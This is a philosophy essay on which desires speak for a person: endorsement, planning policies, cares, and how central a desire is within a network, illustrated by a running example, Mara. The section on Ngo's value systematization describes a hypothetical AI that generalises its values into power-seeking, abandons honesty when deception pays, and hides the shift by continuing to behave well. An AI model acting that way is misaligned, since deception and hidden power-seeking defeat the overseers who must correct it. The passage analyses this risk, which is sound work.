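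The original account has fairly clear implications for Mara's desires. Her desire to be an attentive friend comes from her judgment that attentive friendship is worth having, so it belongs to her standpoint. Her desire to outdo her brother doesn't, because she thinks the rivalry is childish, although she may by now value the legal career it led her into. She sees a small value in being amused, but her urge to scroll on her phone is far stronger than that value warrants. The account can also explain why she insists at ten that scrolling is just what she needs. Watson observes that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgments, so that she finds its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts.

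### Bratman's self-governing policies

Value judgments leave many choices open. Mara may think that a career in law, a career in teaching and a quieter life with more time for her friends would all be worth having, and no further judgment may rank them. People often settle such questions by committing themselves to one answer and organizing other things around it. Bratman built his account of identification on this capacity for planning, in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), and later essays. The argument runs roughly as follows:

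1. People do not decide everything afresh. They make plans for particular occasions, and they adopt policies, which are plans for occasions that recur.
2. Some policies concern how the person will deliberate. Bratman calls these self-governing policies. A writer may have a policy of giving honesty a good deal of weight in her work, and someone else a policy of being less swayed by impatience.
3. A self-governing policy gives a desire a role in practical reasoning, or denies it one. If the policy supports the desire, the person treats its object as an end that justifies taking steps towards it.
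4. On a broadly Lockean view of personal identity, which descends from the philosopher John Locke, someone remains the same person over time because of overlapping psychological ties, such as the tie between an intention and its later execution.
5. Self-governing policies help to create and sustain these ties. If Mara adopts a policy in January, it shapes what she does in March, when she carries it out as something she has already settled.
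6. Such policies therefore help to constitute the person who persists through time, and Bratman concludes that they can speak for her.

He adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy. Unlike Frankfurt, he takes satisfaction to mean that the policy does not conflict with her other policies about what to treat as a reason. According to Gorman, in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, he also requires her to be satisfied when she acts, because someone can be so detached when forming a plan that an act that breaks it is still attributable to her.

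Bratman has a better answer to the regress objection than Frankfurt had in 1971, because a policy, unlike a passing wish about one's motives, coordinates a person's life over months and years. Even so, a person can be alienated from a policy that does this very well. Suppose Mara has always avoided arguments with her friends. She treats keeping the peace as a reason in every conversation, and this policy has affected which friends she has and what they expect of her. Eventually she realizes that some of them exploit it. She feels condemned to the policy, even though it connects her past with her present as well as any policy could.

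Bratman could reply that Mara is no longer satisfied with the policy. That would be right if she had adopted a conflicting policy, such as speaking up. But she may have adopted no such policy and just feel trapped by the one she has. He could also deny that a policy helps to constitute her identity unless she identifies with it, but then he would be assuming the identification he set out to explain. So the Authority Problem remains, because some of the ties that make Mara the same person from year to year may be ones she wants to be rid of.

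Bratman's account gives Mara's partner unusually definite guidance about which request concerning the phone speaks for her. When she asks on Sunday for the phone to be hidden, she states a policy about how much weight her evening urges should have. On Tuesday she only expresses a desire that the policy was meant to deal with. This assumes that the policy actually guides her. If she announces it every Sunday and abandons it every Tuesday, it does little to organize her conduct, and her partner has less reason to give Sunday's request priority. Her desire to be an attentive friend speaks for her if she has a policy of treating her friends' troubles as reasons, as she seems to. The account gives little guidance on her wish to walk in the rain, because she has no policy about it.

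Mara's rivalry is awkward for Bratman's account. She has no policy in favour of it, but it has connected her twenties to her thirties more closely than most policies would. If a state gets its authority from holding a life together, states other than policies could have that authority too. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, notes that the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has adapted Bratman's argument to cares, which she thinks sustain the same connections over time.

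### Sripada's cares

Sripada asks when people are morally responsible for what they do. Like some other philosophers, he holds that a person is responsible for an action only if it expresses her "deep self", the part of her psychology that is fundamental to her as an agent. He thinks this self consists of cares, and that Watson and the early Frankfurt made it too intellectual.

To show where cares are found, Sripada describes a student, Katya, who wants to catch a bus. She wants the bus to get to class, the class to complete her chemistry requirement, and the requirement to qualify as a doctor. The series ends with her concern to relieve suffering, which serves no further purpose. A care is more than a desire at the end of such a series, however. It involves dispositions of four kinds:

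- She is motivated to promote the thing for its own sake.
- She is motivated to go on caring about it, as in Frankfurt's later account. If someone offered her a pill that would erase the care, she would not be indifferent, and even if she chose to take it, part of her would feel a loss.
- She tends to judge that the thing is good, or that there are reasons to promote it.
- Her emotions follow its fortunes. A man who cares about children displaced by war in Sudan is anxious when a hostile United Nations resolution is coming, glad when the children's situation improves and sad when it gets worse.

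A person may never display these dispositions. Sripada thinks a care can exist even if something prevents the person from feeling or judging as she otherwise would, just as a poison is still a poison if an antidote stops it from killing anyone. People can also be wrong about what they care about. For example, a man with a puritanical upbringing believes he cares about sexual propriety, when he really cares about pleasing his family and church.

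Sripada uses the same man against Watson. The man may condemn sex even in his coolest moments, yet the judgment reflects his upbringing and not his self, so a theory based on value judgments has to explain which judgments count. Sripada suspects that requiring better information or better reasoning wouldn't help, because one could always imagine a judgment that passed the test without speaking for the person. But his objection depends on stipulating that the man doesn't care about propriety. If we knew only that someone had calmly condemned sex for forty years and lived accordingly, it would be presumptuous to tell him that his real self disagreed.

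On this account, an action expresses a care if the care has a strong enough motivational influence in favour of the action during the psychological process that produces it. It isn't enough for the care to cause the action. Sripada imagines a father whose son is missing in Afghanistan, and who worries until he gets a headache and takes an aspirin. His concern for his son helps cause him to take the aspirin, but it doesn't favour taking it in the way it would favour joining a search.

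On Sripada's account, a person's actions and emotions can express their cares without conscious deliberation or endorsement. Suppose a woman who has just moved to the American Midwest happens to smile at a stranger, who beams back. This pleases her because she cares about other people's happiness, and in time she forms a habit of smiling at people, perhaps without knowing it. Her smiles express that care because it helped to train the habit. Similarly, a selfish film director expects to win several prizes and feels only jealousy when his son wins one instead. His jealousy expresses a care because a care shaped his emotional reaction.

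This is the main advantage Sripada claims over theories that require reflection. People blame one another for forgetting anniversaries or laughing at the wrong things, even though nobody reflectively endorses doing these things. They also give credit for acts that go against a person's judgment. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but when slave hunters question him, he lies to protect Jim. Huck seems to deserve praise for the lie, but it would be hard to see why on Watson's original account, because the lie opposes Huck's judgment about what to do. Sripada takes the example from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, whose own theory depends on how well a motive is integrated with the rest of a person's attitudes.

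Weak-willed acts, in which people freely do what they think they shouldn't, raise a related difficulty. If the deep self consisted of a person's considered judgments, such acts could not express it. Sripada replies that a person can rationally care about two incompatible things, although it is irrational to judge both that an action is best and that it isn't. The deep self may also contain bad or foolish cares, and an action can express the deep self by expressing just one of its elements. A dieter who cares about her health may therefore express her self-indulgence when she gives in to temptation. On this view, compulsion differs from weakness of will because no part of the self supports the compulsive act.

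That distinction is hard to apply to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He presumably cares about pleasure, like most people, and the drug gives him some. Sripada denies that taking it expresses the addict's self, because the addict ranks his health and relationships far above that kind of pleasure. But the dieter may rank her health above cake just as firmly. If a ranking can disqualify the addict's care for pleasure, it seems able to disqualify hers too. One could answer that the dieter, unlike the addict, has a competing set of priorities that favours the present. We would then need a way to tell them apart that didn't rely on our prior opinion about which of them to blame.

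Sripada's account is the most likely of the three to make the rivalry part of Mara's self. She wants to beat her brother for its own sake, and her mood rises and falls with his results. Her disowning the rivalry doesn't settle whether she cares about it. If she could take a pill that would leave her unmoved by his promotions, and felt even slightly reluctant, that would be evidence that she does. She also cares about her friends, so two of her cares may conflict. When she scrolls instead of ringing them, she probably acts from weakness and expresses a fondness for ease, and a neglected friend may fairly object. Even her walk in the rain may come from something she cares about. Sripada discusses a woman who goes to an amusement park on a whim, and he suspects the idea attracted her because she cares about company, new experiences or fun. Mara may similarly care about solitude or the outdoors,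 though it is easy to invent such explanations afterwards.

Sripada's answer to the Authority Problem is that something cannot engage a person's motives, commitments, judgments and feelings in all these ways and yet be unimportant or alien to her. The claim about importance is hard to deny, but the claim about alienation is less secure, since the rivalry might matter a great deal to Mara even if she hates that it does. He also says that a care belongs to the self whatever the person thinks of it, which means it can speak for someone who disowns it. His reason is that a care, unlike a bare urge, makes something matter to her. That is a fairly good reason to hold Mara responsible for a cutting remark to her brother, but a much weaker reason to help her outdo him, because Sripada allows that people can care about things that are unworthy or self-destructive.

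### Gorman's ordinary terms for the deep self

Some philosophers distrust phrases such as "deep self", but Gorman replies that the experience behind them is real and that theorists can describe it without metaphor. Josh Hanagarne, who has Tourette's syndrome, wrote that he thought of it as a parasite and named it Misty. Abi Flynn, who has misophonia, a condition in which harmless repetitive sounds cause intense distress, compared her reactions to a demon taking over. The philosopher Terence Penelhum dismissed talk of desires that aren't one's own as "moral trickery". But people can disclaim a bodily twitch without raising suspicion, and Gorman thinks that critics generalize too quickly from their own experience, in which disowning a desire would usually be an excuse.

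Gorman explains the self as the agent's side of the boundary between the agent and her circumstances, which can include things in her own body. Suppose someone has a very itchy elbow, and a donor will give $100 to famine relief if she doesn't scratch it. The itch is part of the situation she has to deal with, and it makes the task harder, much as a steep staircase makes it harder to reach the top floor. When we assess her, we look at how she copes with the itch. A motive from which she is wholly alienated is likewise part of her circumstances.

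On Gorman's analysis, a motive is internal only if the person approves to some degree of being moved by it. She needn't think that the action is right, or even notice that she approves. She counts as approving if, were she to reflect at the time with her other attitudes unchanged, she would see some merit in acting on the motive. Gorman argues that endorsing, valuing, planning and caring each guarantee at least this much approval, so the defenders of these accounts can be understood as disagreeing about which states guarantee it.

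Approval is itself an attitude, so a person could be estranged from it. Someone might hate that he sees some value in humiliating a waiter. But Gorman claims less for approval than Frankfurt claimed for endorsement. Gorman treats it as a precondition for attributing an action to someone, and separates attribution from what is authentic in a person. Arpaly's example of Lynn, who discovers that she is a lesbian and wishes she weren't, shows why the distinction matters. If Lynn acted on her desires without approving of them in any way, the act might be compulsive, but the desires could still be an authentic part of her that she ought to embrace.

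By this low standard, most of what Mara wants is internal. She would see some value in half an hour of amusement, and probably in beating her brother too. The urge to scroll would be external only on nights when she no longer gets anything out of the feed but keeps scrolling anyway. That may be right if the question is whether to blame her, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose which of her internal desires to serve.

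### Accounts without a privileged state

Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, argues that the trouble comes from a structure that many of these theories share. She calls them hierarchical, in a broad sense that includes Watson as well as Frankfurt, because each gives one part of the person authority over the rest. Following the philosopher Sarah Buss, she first asks how such theories can explain actions that are intentional but not autonomous. If Mara's values are her point of view and the urge to scroll overwhelms them, it is unclear why scrolling is something she does rather than something that happens to her. If the theorist replies that the urge is part of her too, it is unclear why her values, but not the urge, help determine what counts as governing herself.

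Whittingham draws here on Buss's view that nobody intentionally does what she prefers, all things considered, not to do. Weakness of will looks like a counterexample. Buss would answer that a person who takes another slice of cake may be against eating cake in general but prefer to eat it this evening, given her craving. Some lapses fit this description. In others, the person seems to think throughout that she should stop, and whether she still "prefers" to go on depends largely on how much we take the word to imply.

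The other objection is that these theories don't explain how the governing part of a person controls the rest. Watson has at least a partial answer. On his view, valuing something is already a way of wanting it, so a value judgment doesn't need another source of motivation.

Whittingham's alternative is a "horizontal" account, in which no part of the self rules the others. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and it depends on how a person conceives of a decision and how many considerations enter into it. At ten at night, Mara sees a choice between the phone and boredom. At breakfast, she considers her friend, her sleep and how she felt the last time. On this account, her breakfast decision is more autonomous because more of her life bears on it. This is an attractive way to compare decisions but less useful for sorting desires, since Mara could think carefully about her whole life and still accept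 a job because the firm outranks her brother's.

Richard Moran's account avoids the Authority Problem in a different way, by denying that identification requires a further mental state. Many philosophers take an action to be an event caused by a person's beliefs and desires. Because that description leaves out the person herself, they may look for a mental state to stand in for her, and any such state needs authority of its own. Moran instead starts with a person who responds to reasons. When she wants something because she sees value in it, and would stop wanting it if she stopped seeing the value, her wanting is already an exercise of her agency. A desire becomes alien when she can see no value in its object and it persists anyway.

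If Mara learns that her friend's operation has moved to next week, her wish to ring tonight disappears, because her reason for ringing no longer holds. Her wish to walk in the rain is hers in the same way, since she expects to enjoy the walk and would lose interest if the rain turned to hail. By contrast, her urge to scroll often continues after she has seen that there is nothing new. Her rivalry with her brother also seems unaffected by what she knows, since she still feels it despite being convinced that his success takes nothing from her. Moran's account can also accommodate someone who embraces a thrill without judging it best, because she only has to see some value in it.

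Its defenders still have to explain how a person can be the source of her actions if this means more than that certain states in her cause them, and most attempts have been controversial. Love is a further difficulty. Parents usually go on loving a child who loses the qualities they once admired, and few of them regard that love as alien. If a defender replies that they are responding to the child and not to the child's merits, then a great deal will count as responding to a reason, perhaps including Mara's feeling that she has to beat this particular man because he is her brother.

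## Centrality, breadth and generality in a network of desires

Much of Mara's life depends on her wish to outdo her brother, and little on her desire to be an attentive friend. Some philosophers think such differences show which desires make a person who she is. On their view, a desire counts because of its place among her other attitudes, whether or not she approves of it.

### Noggle's web of self

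Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, wanted to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. He thought that a person benefits from getting what she wants only if her wants reflect, or at least respond to, her deepest concerns. He therefore needed a way to distinguish those concerns from her other wants.

Noggle's model is the American philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of belief", in which a belief's position depends on its connections with other beliefs. Beliefs such as "it is raining" lie near the edge, and a glance out of the window can change them. Truths of logic and arithmetic lie near the centre, because a person could hardly give them up without revising most of what she thinks. Noggle puts religious and political convictions near the centre as well. A Marxist and an admirer of capitalism will understand the same strike differently,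 and either would have to rethink a great deal after changing their mind. Noggle thinks such a conversion might alter someone's thinking almost as radically as ceasing to believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

He suggests that desires form a similar web:

1. At the centre are a few core desires, whose objects are usually very general. They are states of affairs that a person can bring about in many ways, such as being loved or fighting oppression.
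2. Beliefs about how to get things turn core desires into more particular ones. If Tom wants to fight oppression and thinks that a certain charity does so, he will want the charity to prosper.
3. Further beliefs produce desires to do particular things, such as sending the charity £50 on Friday.
4. Influence runs mostly from the centre outwards. If Tom learns that the charity wastes its money, he will no longer want to send the £50, but he will still want to fight oppression. If he stopped caring about oppression, he would probably lose both desires.

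Noggle suggests that some core desires are probably innate, including those for food, love, self-esteem, achievement and pleasure. Others differ from person to person, including values, such as honesty and loyalty, and projects, such as raising a family or pursuing the truth. Noggle holds that a person's core desires and convictions constitute her self. Passing wants, like Mara's wish to walk home in the rain, can come and go without affecting it.

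Noggle means this psychologically. He imagines events that turn him into a neo-Nazi. The neo-Nazi would be the same physical being, but Noggle could not identify with him, because the man would oppose nearly everything Noggle cares about. So Noggle can agree with Velleman that Agamemnon survives the loss of an essential concern. Noggle also uses the difference between core and peripheral desires to limit how far a theory of well-being may correct what people want.

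On this view, second-order desires get their importance only from core desires. Noggle thinks people usually draw on their core desires when they endorse or reject one of their desires. A woman's commitment to honesty, for example, may lead her to wish she were less inclined to flatter her boss. But a second-order desire can also have a shallow source. Noggle says that if it conflicts with a core desire, the core desire is the one that constitutes who the person is.

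Mara wants to be rid of her rivalry with her brother. If she picked up this wish from a magazine article about jealous siblings, and little else in her life is connected with it, then on Noggle's view the rivalry is part of her but the wish to lose it is not. If the wish comes from a commitment to kindness that also affects how she treats her clients and colleagues, then two of her core desires conflict.

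Noggle doesn't argue for this claim at length, though he admits in a note that defenders of second-order desires will disagree. But his view has a good answer to the regress objection. A core desire doesn't need a further attitude to support it, because it owes its standing to the desires that depend on it. His view also partly addresses the Authority Problem. Mara may feel estranged from a core desire, but we have an independent reason to treat it differently from an urge, since much less of her would remain without it. That is a reason to think the desire is hers, though it may not be a reason for her to act on it.

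Noggle describes core desires as general, as ends in themselves, as foundations for other desires, and as desires that a person can't imagine losing without imagining a change in who she is. These properties don't always occur together. Mara's rivalry supports much of her life, but it isn't general, because it is directed at one man. The desire for food is arguably basic, but nearly everyone has it, so it does little to make Mara the particular person she is. Noggle also says that evidence from psychology "strongly suggests" that a few core desires underlie most or all motivation. He cites textbooks and theoretical works but reports no measurements, so the claim that there are only a few is best treated as a hypothesis.

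Noggle accepts that there is no sharp boundary between core and periphery, and that people probably have more than one core. He discusses the philosopher Connie Rosati's example of Randy, who has memorized *The Virtue of Selfishness*, by the novelist Ayn Rand, and has organized his life around her philosophy. Other people, including his family, find him rude and dogmatic, and he longs for company. Noggle concludes that Randy may have two core values that he cannot satisfy together. If so, both are his, and their position in the web doesn't tell him which to keep. Randy would have to ask which choice fits better with the rest of his core values.

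### The whole self and Huckleberry Finn

The same idea can help explain praise and blame. Weakness of will, or akrasia, usually leads people to do something worse than what they judge best. In inverse akrasia, someone does the right thing while believing it is wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, argue that such people can deserve praise, and that theories that identify a person with her reflective judgments cannot explain why.

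Huckleberry Finn's lie to protect Jim is the standard example. Huck believes he has done wrong because he was brought up to think that helping a runaway slave is a kind of theft.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, how much praise or blame someone deserves for an act depends on how well the motives behind it are integrated with her whole personality, so they don't look for a part of Huck that represents him. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. It makes no difference whether the motive comes from reasoning or appetite.

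To apply this to Huck, we have to know how deep his racist convictions go. Perhaps his attachment to Jim affects almost everything he does on the river, and the convictions are little more than sentences he has learned to repeat. In that case the lie is well integrated and Huck deserves a good deal of credit. If the convictions are as deep as the attachment, the lie expresses only one side of him, and he deserves less. This is awkward, because people often admire someone more for doing right in spite of a bad upbringing that still has a hold on him. A defender could reply that they are admiring how hard it was for him, which is different from how fully the act was his own.

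The character in the book may also not fit the description. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, does not support the lessons that Arpaly and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett draw from it. The theory doesn't strictly need Twain's Huck, since any possible boy with the right psychology would do. But Clarke's criticism is a reminder that philosophers usually stipulate how deep a character's motives are, whereas with real people they would have to find out.

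Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is closer to Sripada's than the names suggest. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out that when Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea of a "real self", they are clearly targeting the version that equates it with consciously endorsed motives. Sripada rejects that version too. The theories differ over conflict between a person's motives. For Sripada, an act can express a person's self by expressing just one of her cares, even if some of her other cares oppose it. Arpaly and Schroeder treat expression as a matter of degree, and deep opposition reduces it.

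Suppose Mara makes a cutting remark to her brother at dinner. The rivalry behind it is deep, but so is her love for him. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, the remark is less fully hers than it would be if she simply disliked him. Her belief that the rivalry is childish reduces her blame further only if that belief is also deep. The view can treat compulsive stealing the same way. If a woman's urge to steal is unconnected to anything else she wants and conflicts with a lifelong concern for honesty, we learn little about her from the theft, much less than we would if she had built her friendships and income around stealing.

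### Five measures of a desire

Noggle's view and Arpaly and Schroeder's both depend on how deep a desire is, but depth could mean several things. It helps to define five measures separately:

- **Strength** is the force of a desire, for example how much it moves a person to act.
- **Breadth** is the range of situations and choices in which the desire is at work.
- **Generality** is how abstract the desire's object is, and so how many different things would satisfy it.
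- **Support** is the number of the person's other desires that would go if this one went. It is one way to put a number on centrality.
- **Resistance to change** is how much experience, information or effort it would take to get rid of the desire.

*Dimensions of Desire Strength* (Burdman, 2025) argues that the strength of a desire is several things. One is how intensely a person feels the desire. A psychiatrist may feel strongly attracted to a patient, yet want more strongly to do right by him and keep her career. Felt intensity also changes with what people expect. Burdman cites a 1998 study by Juliano and Brandon in which smokers reported stronger cravings when experimenters led them to believe they could smoke soon. Burdman thinks their desire for a cigarette may have become more noticeable without becoming stronger.

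How good a person thinks something is can also be a poor measure of how strongly they desire it. A depressed man who believes he deserves nothing good may strongly want bad things to happen to him. In their later work, Schroeder and Arpaly instead measure a desire by how powerfully getting its object would act as a reward and so shape what the person learns. Burdman accepts this as part of what people mean by a strong desire, but not all of it.

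Another possible measure is a desire's power to produce action, but this is hard to infer from behaviour, because a powerful desire can lose to a more powerful one, and some strong desires don't lead to action at all. Burdman imagines someone who desperately wants a war to end and believes that nothing he does will affect it. He feels no inclination to do anything in particular, but he keeps thinking about the war.

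Burdman thinks that recurrence, or how often a desire comes back, is another kind of strength. It is especially important in addiction. An addict may be able to resist any single craving but eventually give in because there are so many. Some craving questionnaires therefore ask how often cravings occur as well as how intense they are. Finally, a desire may be strong because it persists. A professional athlete may go on wanting to compete through years of dieting, training and stress. By contrast, a pregnant woman who has never liked strawberries may crave them intensely one afternoon and never again.

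According to Burdman, none of these dimensions is the real measure of a desire's strength, although one may suit a given purpose better. So the question of whether Mara's urge to scroll is stronger than her rivalry with her brother may have no single answer, because the urge comes back every evening but the rivalry has lasted since childhood. Burdman also counts a desire's ability to withstand opposition as part of its persistence, and therefore of its strength. It is clearer to keep resistance to change separate from strength, because a faint desire can be as hard to get rid of as a violent one.

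Breadth and generality are also easy to confuse. The desire for good coffee has a rather specific object, but it may affect where someone stays on holiday, which way she walks to work and where she meets her friends. The desire for justice has a far more general object, but someone may think about it only when she votes.

One desire is more general than another if everything that would satisfy the second would also satisfy the first, but not the other way round. By this test, a desire for company is more general than a desire for a dog's company. But the test leaves many desires unranked, such as Mara's desires to be an attentive friend and to beat her brother, because something can satisfy either one without satisfying the other. To rank these two, we have to rely on a rougher judgment of how abstract they are. Being an attentive friend seems somewhat more abstract, since it doesn't depend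 on any particular person.

### Mara's network

Suppose that Mara's wish to outdo her brother supports five other wants:

- to stay in law
- to stay at her present firm
- to make partner by the time she is forty
- to work on cases that get into the newspapers
- to run a marathon every spring

Her desire to be an attentive friend supports only one other desire, to keep a list of her friends' important dates. Nothing depends on her desire to scroll or her wish to walk in the rain. She also vaguely wants things to go well. The figures below are invented, but they fit what we know about her.

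| What Mara wants | Strength: times she acts on it, out of ten conflicts | Breadth: kinds of situation, out of twelve | Generality: rank | Support: other wants that would go | Resistance to change: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To scroll on her phone | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| To outdo her brother | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| To be an attentive friend | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| To walk home in the rain | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
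| That things go well | No conflicts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The phone ranks first for strength, friendship for breadth and the rivalry for support. Friendship affects how Mara behaves at lunch, on holiday, in the office and when she answers messages, but few of her lasting plans depend on it. She has thought the rivalry childish for fifteen years and still feels it, so it ranks high for resistance to change. Her desire to be an attentive friend is more fragile than she would like to think, and it might fade within a couple of years if she moved abroad and her friends stopped replying.

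The measures have no common unit, so adding them together requires choosing weights, and Mara's psychology doesn't determine what those weights should be. The rivalry comes first if we weight support heavily, and friendship comes first if we weight breadth heavily.

The desire that things go well is the most general of Mara's desires. It is also the most resistant to change, because it is hard to imagine any experience that would make her give it up. But it cannot guide her choices on its own. If she has to choose between working late and visiting a friend in hospital, it does not favour either option until she has used her other desires and values to decide what going well would involve.

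Mara's general desire for things to go well looks like a summary of her particular desires rather than their source. In wanting her friend to recover, she already wants things to go well in one respect, which might suggest that the general desire supports all the others. But she didn't come to care about her friend by working out that her friend's recovery would be one way for things to go well.

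This is a problem for anyone who identifies a person's deepest desires by how general they are. Noggle says only that core desires are usually very general, and he also requires them to support other desires. This requirement excludes empty desires, because a desire can combine with beliefs about means to produce new desires only if its end is reasonably definite. It also allows some very specific desires to count as core. For example, a father's desire that his sick daughter should live may, for a year, support nearly everything else he wants.

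### The problem of counting desires

In the example, the rivalry supports five desires and friendship supports only one, the desire to keep a list of important dates. But Mara has six close friends, so we could count that desire as six, one for each friend's dates. Friendship would then support six desires to the rivalry's five, although nothing about Mara has changed. We could also combine her desires to stay in law, stay at her firm, make partner and work on well-known cases into one desire for a distinguished legal career. The rivalry would then support only two desires.

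Splitting the supporting desire also changes the result. If Mara has one desire to outdo her brother in the field of law and another to outdo him at running, the first supports four of the five wants and the second supports only the marathons. Her rivalry in running then counts as no more central than her desire to be an attentive friend.

One natural rule is to count two desires as separate if Mara could lose one and keep the other. This rule favours the larger count, because she could fall out with one friend and stop caring about that friend's birthday while still remembering everyone else's. It would also add a desire each time she wants to answer a particular message, and friendship would soon have hundreds. We could exclude these by counting only what Burdman calls standing desires, which are lasting dispositions to want something, rather than episodes of feeling them. But we still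 wouldn't know whether she has one standing desire about her friends' dates or six.

How desires are described raises a further difficulty. As Noggle points out, someone who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus may want to see one without wanting to see the other. Mara may want to beat her brother's best marathon time without knowing what it is. When she learns that it is three hours and forty minutes, she comes to want to run faster than that. We could call this a new desire or a better description of an old one, and the count depends on which we choose.

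A better approach is to weight desires by how much of Mara's time they take up. Suppose the five wants that depend on the rivalry take about fifty-five hours a week, and the list of dates takes ten minutes. The rivalry is then far more central, and splitting a desire makes no difference, since its parts share the same hours. But the hours exaggerate the rivalry's importance, because if she had never wanted to beat her brother, she would still have had a job, and it might have taken just as long. Hours are also a crude guide to what matters, since ten minutes on the phone to a frightened friend may matter more to Mara than a week of reading contracts.

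The definition of support also has two problems. First, it concerns what would happen if a desire went away now, which may differ from how the other desires began. Mara took up running because of her brother, but she may have come to enjoy it. If so, she would keep running without the rivalry, and the rivalry's score drops from five to four. Second, two motives can each be enough to sustain a desire. If Mara wants to make partner both to beat her brother and to earn more money, she would still want it if she lost only one of those motives. The definition therefore counts neither as a support, even though the desire would disappear if she lost both. We could give each motive half the credit, but that would only be a convention.

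Noggle suggests in a note that centrality may not be perfectly transitive, meaning that if one desire is more central than a second, and the second is more central than a third, the first need not be more central than the third. Something similar is true of support. Suppose Mara wants to stay at her firm because of the rivalry, and wants to keep her expensive flat because it is near the firm. If she no longer had the rivalry, she might still keep the flat, because she might take a job with a charity in the next street.

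These problems also make centrality hard to measure. A psychologist would need to know what a person would still want if she lost a particular desire. The psychologist could ask her, but people may predict such things badly. Observing her after a change in her life might be more informative. If Mara's brother left the law to become a teacher, we could see over the next few years whether she stopped caring about making partner, but we would still have to separate the effect of losing the rivalry from the effects of everything else that happened to her.

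Support is still useful. Much more of Mara's life depends on the rivalry than on her wish to walk in the rain, and any reasonable way of counting will show that. Problems arise when two desires have fairly similar support, or when someone wants to turn centrality into a score for making decisions.

### Value systematization

A person's network of desires also changes, sometimes because she thinks about it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one such change in *Value systematization* (2023), his term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as examples of simpler, broader values. Someone who dislikes river pollution, whaling and the felling of old trees may come to see all three as harm to nature and begin to think of herself as an environmentalist. Someone who loved winning games as a child may come to want achievement on a large scale.

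Ngo compares this with science, where physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as a new theory has to balance simplicity against fitting the data, a new value has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, or preserving the values and goals the agent already has. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever maximizes overall welfare. It is simple and gives answers where many other moral views are unclear. But it requires people to give up some strong moral convictions, so Ngo thinks it appeals mostly to those who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism.

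The comparison with science has limits. A scientific theory is tested against evidence that doesn't depend on what the scientist wants to be true. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, doubts that desires aim at anything the way beliefs aim at truth, and so doubts that the case for coherent beliefs applies to desires. Ngo himself notes that people rarely feel a need to systematize their taste in food.

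Systematization puts a new desire at the centre of the network and makes older ones depend on it, so the older ones can stop motivating a person when they no longer serve the new one. Ngo imagines a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only because it usually has good effects, and starts lying whenever that is useful. A desire's place in the network may therefore reflect how a person has organized her values rather than what she cared about first.

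A commenter on Ngo's post asks why anyone would let this happen. If you care about three things for their own sake, and a fourth sums them up, you have no reason to start caring about the fourth instead. You might use it as a shortcut, but you would check it against what you really care about. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague for this. Two moral rules may conflict, with nothing in either to determine which takes priority. A broader principle can resolve the conflict, but it may also change what the rules mean.

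His reply explains why people look for broader principles but doesn't show that they need them. Another commenter suggests that a person could decide that one rule takes priority in a certain kind of case and add exceptions with experience, much as chess players learn to make finer judgments. Mara might deal with a conflict between honesty and kindness this way for her whole life.

Ngo is mainly interested in AI. He expects that an advanced system would at first learn a mixture of values linked to the behaviour that earned reward in training. These would include welcome values, such as honesty and obedience, and less welcome ones, such as stockpiling resources or appearing trustworthy whether or not the system is. He expects the system's behaviour to be broadly acceptable at this stage, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of its values at once.

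Systematization could remove that protection. A system that values emotional connections with people, or looking trustworthy, might come to treat these as instances of gaining influence over humans. One that values curiosity, new tools and resources might come to want power over the world. These aims are about as general as the desire that things go well, but they are far from empty, because an agent that wants power can rank almost any two options by how much power they would give it, even in situations it never encountered in training. The system might then value honesty only as a means, and would have a reason to abandon it when deception worked better.

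Such a change might be hard to notice. Ngo points out that a system could keep behaving well after its values had shifted, because good behaviour would still be useful to it. The shift might also happen only when the system entered a new situation. He compares this to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning.

Systematization could also have good results. In another of Ngo's examples, a system that values obedience and human morality comes to want whatever humans would have wanted in some idealized setting. He worries that it is hard to predict which broader value a system would arrive at. He accepts that the whole idea is very speculative and supports it with analogies and hypothetical cases, not experiments.

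Ngo also describes the opposite process, which he calls value concretization. A person who starts out caring about friendship in general may gradually come to care mainly about a few particular friends. Similarly, a system that has learned to want resources, but then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, might end up wanting just money. Ngo thinks this could sometimes make a system safer. If the system behaved well only to serve some hidden aim, and that aim hardly ever affected what it did, further training might remove the aim and leave the good behaviour.

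## Whether depth gives a desire authority

A desire can become central to someone's life because she has thought hard about it, or because she was once too frightened to want anything else. Philosophers could therefore agree about which of Mara's desires are deep and still disagree about whether she should follow them. Noggle ties a person's good to her deepest concerns, and Frankfurt gives the highest authority to what she wholeheartedly loves. Their opponents reply that a desire's depth is a fact about what someone is like and doesn't settle what she ought to do.

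Richard Arneson sides with the opponents in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), an essay on theories that explain a person's good by her desires. He argues that desires are not better for being entrenched. A desire is entrenched to the extent that it is hard to remove, and a harmful desire can be as hard to remove as a good one. The essay opens with Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights*, in which Catherine declares "I am Heathcliff." The passion between them is about as central as a desire can be, yet it ruins several lives, including their own.

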